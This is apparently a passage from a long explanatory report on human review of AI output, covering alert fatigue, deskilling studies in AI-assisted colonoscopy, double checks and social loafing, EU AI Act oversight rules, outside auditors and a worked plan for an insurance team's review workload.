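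But low acceptance could also be partly why some clinicians get more reminders, and more repeats, since a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to return at the patient's next visit. The study compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot separate the two directions of causation. Many overrides are correct, for instance when the patient has already refused the vaccine, so a lower acceptance rate does not necessarily mean worse care.

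The workload finding is also limited, because Ancker and colleagues measured workload by patients and visits per year, which mostly shows who worked more at those clinics. A part-time doctor with hectic mornings would count as having a light workload. The result therefore doesn't contradict the airport studies, in which detection fell when bags came quickly.

Ancker's team found little evidence of desensitisation, but only six new reminders had been in use long enough to follow. Only one of these, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a drop, which may be because patients who come late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. In an earlier study that the team cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

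The safest lesson for AI warnings is to make each one informative before adding another. A "check the deadline" label on all 140 of the insurance reviewer's letters gives her no reason to check any particular one, so the warning should appear only when the deadline in a letter differs from the one in the policy. If she dismisses it, it should not reappear unless someone changes the letter. Timing probably matters too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

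A team in Montreal looked for alert fatigue in colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected adenomas on the live video. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract, covers 1,700 procedures. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of the first three patients on their daily list but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day, so the software no longer helped after the first three patients. General tiredness should have lowered both rates, so the doctors may have stopped responding to the marks.

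### Detection without AI in Poland and Norway

A doctor who gets used to the AI's marks might also search less well without them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, whether a doctor used AI depended on the date of the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains that the researchers compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before and after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

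The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and they found cancers in 1.2% of patients, compared with 0.8% before. The drop therefore seems to have been mainly in the detection of less dangerous growths.

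The study has no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the decline in detection. The patients also differed somewhat, but the later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. Adjusting for patient differences made the estimated decline slightly larger.

A more serious objection is that doctors may have hurried because they were busier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The time doctors spent inspecting each bowel would help settle whether they hurried, but Zhou notes that the paper does not report it. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years of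 experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and two co-authors replied to critics of their study in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a correspondence that includes a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. As evidence of a real effect, they cited research suggesting that AI makes doctors look around the image less actively, and findings that automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

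A prospective trial in Norway has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. (Polyps include adenomas and other growths.)

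| Doctors | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, later | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Norwegian trial makes a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A habit of waiting for the AI's marks could persist from one day to the next but disappear after a few months. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have become worse at detecting those. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without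 it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. Among the less experienced, ordinary learning over two years could have hidden some deskilling.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline while they used AI for other patients. That is closer to the Polish situation and counts against a general effect. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that the software's marks draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If that is right, the software does more harm while doctors are using it than after they stop. The comparison was observational, however, so the patients examined without AI may have been more likely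 to have cancer.

Deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but unproven, and a change in how doctors search seems more plausible than the loss of an ability built up over decades. Beginners are a separate concern because they may never acquire the ability. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials in which AI helped such doctors find more adenomas, and calls how well they later perform without it the priority question for research.

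### Regular practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", in which doctors work or train in a simulator with the software disabled, and separate records of how well they do with and without it. In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial in which such practice preserved skill. The closest experimental support described so far is the flight simulation in which ten minutes of manual work improved later monitoring, but that experiment measured attention to a machine over an hour or so and did not test whether people kept their skills over months.

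The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that scheduled practice without AI prevents skill loss. After AI arrived, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies, or 47%, without it. That is far more unaided practice than any clinic would schedule as a remedy, yet detection in those procedures fell. Either AI did not cause the fall, or alternating between days with and without AI does not prevent it. Longer unaided periods might work better, since the Norwegian doctors showed no loss after they stopped using AI, but that trial did not compare schedules.

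How much harm patients face when a clinic switches AI off depends on how much the software helps. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If a clinic switches AI off for one colonoscopy in nine, about 111 patients in every 1,000 go without it, and doctors would miss adenomas in about nine of them that they would have found with AI. Only one or two of these nine would have advanced growths or cancer. At Zhou's own hospital, AI made no measurable difference, so days without it would do patients there little harm. The trials may also exaggerate the benefit. Budzyń and his co-authors suggest that doctors in the comparison groups may have done worse without AI because they had grown used to it.

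It is also hard to find out how often clinicians need to practise. To detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% by the usual statistical standards, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and another 820 from after it. A doctor who worked unaided one day in nine would take years to do that many. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas would be more practical, because it would show what share they find without putting patients at risk, though they may search more carefully when they know it's a test.

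Unaided practice is easier to arrange for written work. A doctor can write her own reply to a message before opening the AI draft, then compare the two. This gives her practice at the whole task and an independent check of the draft. Most doctors in the live pilots hardly need scheduled practice, since they already wrote most replies without using the draft. The insurance reviewer is more at risk of losing practice because she only ever approves letters. If a letter takes her six minutes to write and two to check, writing 16 of her 140 letters herself would add about an hour to her day, so her employer would have to reduce her quota.

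## Second reviewers and outside auditors

Practice without AI may keep a reviewer's skills up, but she will still miss some errors, so organisations usually have a second person check as well. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. The real figure is usually higher, because two colleagues tend to miss the same things.

If p is the share of errors that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

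p² + r·p(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 when the two reviewers miss errors independently and 1 when they always miss the same errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 12% of errors, compared with 4% at a correlation of 0. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of the errors the first missed, although she catches 80% of all errors.

Two reviewers can reach that correlation without copying each other. Suppose that catching one in nine errors requires knowing that deadlines vary by type of policy, and that neither of two reviewers at the insurance company knows this. Both miss all of those errors. If each also misses 10% of the other errors, independently, each misses 20% overall and the pair misses 12%. A third reviewer with the same training would only lower this to just over 11%. A shared AI draft may have a similar effect, because the same fluent but wrong sentence can mislead both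 reviewers.

These figures hold only if people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone. If sharing the task raises each person's miss rate to 30%, the pair misses 19.5% of errors at r = 0.5, about as many as one attentive person.

### Less effort on a shared task

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested whether it cancels the benefit of a second monitor. In two experiments, participants monitored an automated system and cross-checked it for failures while handling other tasks. Some did the monitoring alone and others shared it with a partner. Some of those with partners believed that only the team's performance would count, while the rest expected individual feedback after the experiment.

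People who shared the job and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. The two partners' combined performance was no better than one person's. People who shared the job but expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, and their teams benefited from the second person.

If someone working alone catches 80% of failures, a 25% reduction means each partner in a pair catches 60% and misses 40%. A correlation of only about 0.17 between the partners' misses is then enough to make the pair no better than one person working alone.

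Two smaller experiments gave similar results. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* tested 46 people and found that those who believed a crewmate was also monitoring made fewer cross-checks and missed more unexpected failures. The effect was smaller when people expected individual feedback. In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people tasks like those in a chemical plant's control room. Two people together did not make significantly more cross-checks than one person alone. All these experiments took place in a laboratory, and they don't show whether the promise of feedback still works after months in the same job.

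People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Each picture was blurred except for a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the picture each student inspected and for how long. One group worked alone, and the other received pictures on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct and complete for the first 240 pictures, but it missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

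People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, missing about 15%, while people working after the robot found 3.30, missing about 34%. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture, took about the same time and said they had tried hard. An employer that logged only where people looked and for how long would not have noticed the difference.

This evidence is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits only a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Loafing is also only one possible explanation. By the last 80 pictures, the people working alone had found dozens of defects, while the others had never seen one that the robot had missed, so they had less practice at finding defects unaided and good reason to expect none.

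The robot was still useful. In the last 80 pictures, people who kept its correct marks would have missed fewer than two of the 24 defects, while people working alone, who caught about 80% of all defects, would have missed about five. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek says she expects motivation to drop more in long shifts of routine work with little feedback, but that researchers need to test this in real workplaces.

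Just knowing that a colleague is good at the job can make people check less. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first rarely made mistakes, she checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

### Double checks in practice

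McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, looked for evidence from outside healthcare. They found only nine studies, which covered aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None of the studies showed that two people detected errors better than one, but most were only of fair quality, so they do not prove that a second checker is useless.

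Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a child. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses at work and found that they almost always did the required second check, but rarely independently. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) reports that nurses independently checked 1% of the doses given. In most cases, the first nurse told the second what to expect, and these double checks prevented no more errors than single checks did. Each double check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

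Independent checks work better, though not for everyone. In a 2026 randomised simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines, some with deliberate errors. Each nurse worked under both systems, in random order.

| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
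| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Double checking would have caught about 89% of errors if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated. It caught 77.7%, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses if the nurses tried equally hard under both systems. The less experienced nurses probably did not, because they caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first of two, perhaps because they relied on the second checker. The experienced nurses did worse than the less experienced ones when checking alone. This may be chance, and if so, it exaggerates how much they gained from a second check. Double checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

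ECRI's *Independent double checks* cites a more favourable result. Single checks caught 54% of the errors in which a nurse had the wrong vial, and double checks caught all of them. One would expect two unrelated checks to catch only 79%, so chance or some other advantage must have contributed. Nurses have to work out doses from the patient's weight, and single checks caught only 9% of wrong doses, while double checks caught 33%. A second person may therefore be a poor safeguard against errors that can only be found by redoing the work, and many errors in AI output are of this kind.

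Pairs also seem to do better when they check separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people looked for misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation, and pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

The evidence best supports an arrangement where neither reviewer can see the other's decision and both know that someone will look at their individual results. Some breast screening centres already hide the first reader's opinion, and planted errors make it possible to check each reviewer's results. At the insurance company, the second reviewer should receive the letter without any sign that a colleague has approved it. Having one reviewer start from the policy and the other from the draft would probably also help, because people who check in different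 ways are less likely to miss the same errors.

A second reviewer can also have a different job from the first. In most of the experiments on loafing, both people had the same task. The second operator in Uber's test cars had separate duties, so Uber probably lost more by removing that person than these experiments would suggest.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires a second person only in special cases. Most of its rules on human oversight concern what a single overseer must be able to do. Article 14, in the European Commission's published text as amended in July 2026, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

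Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because they may still trust a fluent draft. The provider could do more by hiding the system's suggestion until reviewers have recorded their own judgement, but Article 14 does not specifically require this.

The exception concerns remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance, for example by their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The formula for joint misses applies here too, with p as the probability that one person confirms a wrong match. The word "separately" suggests independent judgement, but the Article does not require the organisation to hide the first person's decision from the second. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule for law enforcement,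 migration, border control and asylum if they consider two confirmations disproportionate. That could exempt many of the identifications where a mistake would do the most harm.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. The European Commission's text requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Neither article limits the hours a person may spend checking or the number of cases they may handle. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. The text does not mention time, though a regulator could argue that support includes enough of it.

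Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. They want deployers to rotate overseers and train them to recognise signs of fatigue, neither of which the Act explicitly requires.

Deployers have some time to prepare. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's timeline. The Commission's guidance may still address workload. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the May 2026 draft covers only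 which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on compliance was to follow.

Data protection authorities have paid more attention to the time reviewers have. In 2025, the Dutch authority consulted the public on what makes human intervention in automated decisions meaningful, and named time pressure as one factor that can affect the outcome. An insurance reviewer with 40 seconds for a comparison that takes two minutes would clearly be under such pressure, however well trained she is.

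### What outsiders can find

A second reviewer from the same team usually has the same training, manager and quota as the first. In an outside review, people who do not belong to the team or share its targets check the reviewers' work.

In English breast screening, the Screening Quality Assurance Service visits each local service every few years with a team that includes clinicians from elsewhere. The team examines the service's results and procedures, interviews staff and writes a report with recommendations, which the quality assurance staff later follow up. The annual test for readers adds an outside measure of individual skill, because the organisers know which of the test mammograms show cancer.

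Visitors can compare a centre with all the others, which its own managers may find hard to do. An average English centre screens roughly 25,000 women a year and should find about 218 cancers. If its readers find a tenth fewer, the shortfall in one year is 22, which could easily be chance because the standard deviation is about 15. Over three years the shortfall would be about 65, with a standard deviation of 26, and is unlikely to be chance. A 5% decline would still be hard to detect. The centre may also serve women with a lower risk of cancer, so a shortfall is a reason to investigate but does not prove poor reading. Every service takes part in the scheme, so there is no unvisited group to compare with to see how many extra cancers it finds.

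Outsiders may also know something that nobody on the team knows. The two insurance reviewers together miss 12% of errors, mostly because neither knows that deadlines vary. An auditor who knows this, and who misses 20% of errors independently of the reviewers, would reduce the 12% to 2.4% if he read every letter. He can't, but a sample may reveal what the reviewers don't know, and the company can then train them.

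Rereading a sample is a slow way to measure how much reviewers miss, though. Suppose 5% of draft letters contain an error. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, about 0.5% of approved letters are wrong, and if they catch 80%, about 1% are. An auditor would have to reread about 4,700 approved letters from each of two periods, and catch every error in them, to tell these rates apart by the usual statistical standards. About 200 planted errors per period can show the same difference. The auditor should therefore use planted errors to measure the catch rate, and reread letters to find kinds of error nobody thought to plant. The auditor should also choose which errors to plant, because a manager whose bonus depends on the result has a reason to pick easy ones.

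An outsider can also question habits that the team takes for granted. An auditor who asked Uber how many videos of operators its managers had checked would have learned at once that the company had no record of the total.

### Pay, access and familiarity

AI companies have started to promise outside review of their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to having them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An Illinois audit requirement starts in 2028, and it will be harder for a company to abandon than a voluntary promise. But an evaluator at an AI developer cannot tell an insurer whether the insurer's own reviewers open the policy before they approve a letter, so the insurer would have to arrange that audit itself.

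When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the source of the pay mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure again than how well someone has read a letter. Still, an insurer could copy most of this system by having its board or an industry body choose the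 auditor, rather than leaving the choice to the department that produces the letters.

Even an honest auditor can get a false picture if the company decides what he sees. He needs to draw his own sample, include letters that software approved without a reviewer, and see complaints that arrived later. Announced visits are less reliable because people may check more carefully during them. Under Article 26, deployers must keep, for at least six months, any logs under their control that a high-risk system generates automatically. Six months may be too short when customers discover errors a year later. The logs may also show what the system did but not whether the reviewer read the output.

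Embedded evaluators have better access than visiting ones because they can watch ordinary work for months. After a year, an evaluator may understand the work much better, but he may also have adopted the team's assumptions and find it awkward to criticise people he knows well. He is then more likely to miss the same errors they do, which defeats much of the purpose of bringing in an outsider. A company could replace its evaluators every year or two, though each new one would need time to learn the work. It could also have someone who has never met the team reread part of the sample the evaluator checked.

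## Planning the review work of one team

An audit can tell a company how many errors its reviewers miss, but the company still has to decide which items they should read and for how long. Suppose that the insurance company from the earlier examples has ten reviewers, who each spend four hours a day on AI-drafted letters. All figures for this team are assumptions:

- The AI system drafts 2,000 letters a day, and 40 of them (2%) contain a serious error.
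- A proper check takes 3 minutes and catches 85% of serious errors.
- Skimming a letter takes 1.2 minutes and catches 40%.

Checking all 2,000 letters properly would take 100 hours, and the team has 40. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for thorough review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the time reviewers have. When the condition fails, some items go unread or reviewers read each one less carefully. This team can either skim every letter or check 800 properly.

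### What 40 hours of reviewing can catch

| What the team does | Errors in the letters it reads | Errors caught | Reviewing minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims all 2,000 | 40 | 16 | 150 |
| Checks 800 at random | 16 | 13.6 | 176 |
| Checks the 800 riskiest, which contain 75% of the errors | 30 | 25.5 | 94 |
| Checks the 800 riskiest, which contain 45% | 18 | 15.3 | 157 |
| Checks the 800 riskiest, which contain 30% | 12 | 10.2 | 235 |

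Skimming beats random checks because the first minute of reading finds the easiest errors. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people reviewing AI drafts, makes a similar assumption. But the advantage disappears if skimming catches less than 34% of errors, and each reviewer would have to skim 200 letters a day.

With a ranking, the team catches 34 × s errors, where s is the share of all errors that the 800 riskiest letters contain. A random order gives s = 0.40, and the ranking catches more than skimming once s exceeds 0.47. If s is below 0.40, the team would catch more errors by choosing letters at random. That could happen if the software ranks letters by the language model's apparent uncertainty and that uncertainty is low for the worst errors.

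A share of 75% is plausible for a well-trained ranking. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used a statistical model to rank American food-benefit cases by risk of payment error. In the typical state that needed to reduce its errors, a case with an error outranked one without an error about 77% of the time. If the scores of both kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width, the riskiest 40% of cases would contain about 78% of the errors. But that model learned from two years of cases that state auditors had examined in depth, and a team with a new AI system has no such records.

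The ranking can also take account of how much harm an error would do and how easily a reviewer could fix it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, score each answer as

review value = r × c × h / q

Here r is the risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily someone could correct it, h is the harm it would do, and q is the effort of reviewing it. The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review only 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors with a clear correction, and ranking by review value selected about 102. But ranking by review value left more of the severe errors unread, partly because severe errors were often hard to correct. The test gave no credit for holding back a wrong answer that nobody could fix. The insurance reviewer can stop a letter containing such an answer, so her company should probably leave c out.

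The team could check more letters if software pointed to the doubtful passage in each one. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for the benefit cases, assuming that a reviewer needs five minutes to check a specific warning and ten to search one part of a case without a warning. In the median state, reducing errors enough to avoid having to pay part of the benefits cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with scores and warnings together. However, no AI system examined real cases, and the simulation assumed that 80% of its warnings would be right.

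Some errors also leave no trace in the file, such as income that an applicant never declared. Warnings alone therefore brought only 19 of 27 jurisdictions below that level, compared with 26 for the combination. Similarly, software can compare the deadline in a letter with the policy, but it can't account for a phone call that nobody recorded.

### Why some checks should be random

A ranking can work well on average and still miss an entire type of error. At one setting, Park's review-value ranking selected 56 of 60 answers with a wrong number, but none of the 60 that overstated what their evidence covered. A team that read only the selected answers would conclude that its AI system never makes that mistake.

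The insurance team should therefore use some of its checks on a random sample of the letters below the cut-off. If it checks the 720 riskiest letters, which contain 71% of the errors, and 80 random letters from the other 1,280, it catches about 24.8 errors a day instead of 25.5.

That small loss lets the team learn what it is missing. Over 20 working days it checks 1,600 low-ranked letters and should find about 12 errors. If the ranking is worse than the company believes, and the riskiest 720 contain only half of the errors, the team should find about 21. The team can also use the sample to estimate the total number of errors in the low-ranked letters, which most review teams don't know. Twelve errors in one-sixteenth of those letters, at a hit rate of 85%, imply about 226 errors among all of them that month.

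American states already do something similar when they audit a random sample of benefit cases each month. *PairAudit* (2026) builds the idea into the ranking. It assigns some of a fixed number of human reviews to items the original ranking would have left out, and uses the results to decide which items people review next.

Reviewers should not see the risk scores or know which letters were chosen at random, because they may rush letters with low scores. The software should mix the randomly chosen letters with those chosen for risk and show them all in random order. If it puts the riskiest letters first, reviewers will see few errors late in the day, and a fall in detection could be due to either tiredness or the rarity of errors.

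### The working day

A schedule that fills all 240 minutes with three-minute checks leaves no spare time for letters that take longer than average. The plan below therefore gives each reviewer four one-hour sessions of 17 letters each. At three minutes per letter, the checks take 51 minutes of each session, which leaves nine for difficult letters.

| Choice | Plan for the team | Support |
|---|---|---|
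| Session length | At most 60 minutes | Field evidence from airports and breast screening that sessions can exceed 20 minutes; the exact limit is a judgment |
| Stopping early | At any time, without giving a reason | Field evidence, but indirect: people in the longest sessions studied had this freedom |
| Pace | No more than 20 letters an hour | Field evidence that detection falls more when screeners judge many images per minute; the number is a judgment |
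| Rotation | At least 30 minutes of different work between sessions, including some letters written without AI | Mostly judgment, with some laboratory evidence for periods of manual work |
| Slack | Nine minutes in every hour | Judgment and a mathematical model |

The team now plans 680 checks a day, 600 of them on the riskiest letters and 80 on random ones. If the riskiest 600 contain 66% of the errors, the team catches about 23 errors a day, nearly two fewer than it would with every minute booked. But that comparison assumes a reviewer who has fallen behind still catches 85%. In the *Queue & AI* model, each minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it, so when the queue is long, a reviewer needs a stronger warning sign before she looks closely. The slack may therefore reduce the daily catch by less than two errors, or not at all. When the letters are easy, reviewers can use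 the spare minutes to check the next ones on the list, up to the limit on pace.

Reviewers don't always notice when they are tired, so the plan needs a maximum session length. It also needs to let them stop sooner, because a limit that is the same for everyone will be too long for some people on some days.

About 1,320 letters a day go out without anyone reading them. The company should record them as unread. If it tells its customers or a regulator that staff review every letter, it has to let staff skim, find another 60 hours of staff time a day or produce fewer letters.

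### What planted errors can measure

Suppose each reviewer gets one planted error a day. It is safest to put the error in a copy of a letter the company has already dealt with, so that nobody can send it to a customer by accident. After 20 working days, each reviewer has seen 20 planted errors and the team has seen 200.

If a share p̂ of n planted errors is caught, a 95% interval for the true hit rate (the Wilson interval) is

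[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 errors has a measured hit rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. A team that catches 180 of 200 has the same measured hit rate, but its interval is narrower, from about 85% to 93%. The team's interval is somewhat too narrow if its reviewers' hit rates differ a lot.

One month of planted errors can therefore show how the team is doing, but not which reviewers are best. Even if all ten reviewers have a true hit rate of 85%, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them catches 14 or fewer of 20. A manager who warns the lowest scorer each month will often be punishing bad luck. A rested reviewer who catches 85% will still miss about three planted errors a month, so a single miss is too weak a signal for the break, rotation or retraining that Mitchell and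 colleagues suggest it could trigger.

The company could test whether detection falls during the day by planting half of the errors in the first session and half in the last. With one planted error per reviewer per day, it would need two months to collect 200 results from each session, enough to notice a fall in detection from 90% to 80%. A second person should also check a sample of the letters that reviewers flagged, since someone who flags everything would catch every planted error.

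Old cases can contain errors that nobody would think to plant. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend testing reviewers on both old cases and planted errors. For each old case, someone with plenty of time works out the right answer, and the company compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal load. Preparing an old case this way takes longer than inventing an error.

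### Counting corrections as well as detections

A reviewer can notice an error and still leave it in the letter, or replace it with another one. An experiment on teaching videos shows why a company needs to record what reviewers do about an error as well as whether they notice it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos on ten criteria. The participants first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by moving some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these errors were usable.

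Experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They noticed 29% of the errors off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they changed their own scores almost as rarely after a planted error (21%) as after a correct score (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without changing their own rating.

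An expert whose own score was right should not change it when the AI is wrong, so the low revision rate is not a failure in itself. It does show that a team can learn little about the final result from a record of disagreements, or about what people noticed from a record of final results.

The difference matters more for letters, because an error that the reviewer notices stays in the letter until somebody corrects it. Suppose the reviewers flag 170 of 200 planted errors, but only 150 of those letters end up with the right wording. The hit rate is 85%, but customers are protected from only 75% of the errors. The company should therefore compare the final text with the correct one, especially since some doctors in the earlier test of AI-drafted replies edited the draft but left the error in.

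AI agents can have the same problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of them, an agent or a tool reported a problem, but no response removed the error. The study covered only failures, so it would have missed most runs in which a warning worked, and it used a language model to classify the runs. The result is still a reason for a company to check that errors have been fixed when it lets software handle the corrections.

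### Protecting reviewers from the measurements

Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how long people take over each review, how often they disagree with the AI and whether they look up more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could later use the data to judge staff performance. A measure also becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. If the company sets a minimum reading time, for example, reviewers can leave a letter open while they do something else.

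None of the sources tests safeguards against this, so the following are judgments:

- The company tells reviewers that it plants errors and why, but not when.
- Each reviewer sees her own results straight away. Managers see only the team's results, unless a reviewer asks for help.
- Nobody's pay or job depends on the share of planted errors they catch.
- Different reviewers get different planted errors, so that one cannot warn the others.
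- An outside auditor chooses the errors and changes the types regularly.
- The company deletes individual records after a period that it has agreed with staff.

Under the second and third rules, a manager may take longer to notice a reviewer who isn't reading the letters at all. The company could make an exception for clear evidence from its logs, such as 50 approvals in a row without the reviewer opening the policy. It should announce this exception in advance and ask the reviewer for an explanation before acting, since they may know the policy by heart.

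### The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose

In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues sum up their version of Bainbridge's argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that this could also make the AI worse. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the system may learn to produce confident text that is easy to skim.

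Mitchell and colleagues' claim that oversight wears down skill is too general. Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, rather than people who check its output. In the study by Dissanayake's team, people who checked code with an agent caught more errors later in the session, after they had seen their earlier results. Oversight probably wears down skill when people get no feedback and never do the task themselves, and an employer can change both. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe is possible, but they present it as a risk and did not measure it.

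They sort their remedies into six groups. The last column shows how the insurance team could apply them.

| Group | Remedies | Use in the insurance team |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record one's own view first; choose whether and when to see the AI's answer; answer a question before a risky approval; verify before a consequential step | Look up the deadline before opening the draft |
| Decision design | Limit what the AI may do alone; review related actions together; let software check what needs no judgment; design screens that direct attention | Let software compare dates and amounts with the policy |
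| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times, disagreements and requests for information; plant errors; audit past decisions | One planted error per reviewer per day, and random checks |
| Training and exercises | Practise without AI; learn which errors to expect; learn to notice one's own lapses | Write some letters unaided |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks; rotate tasks; divide long or risky jobs into shifts | Four separate sessions a day |
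| Role design | Choose competent overseers; separate them from people who benefit from approval; reward careful checking | Reviewers do not report to the department that sends the letters |

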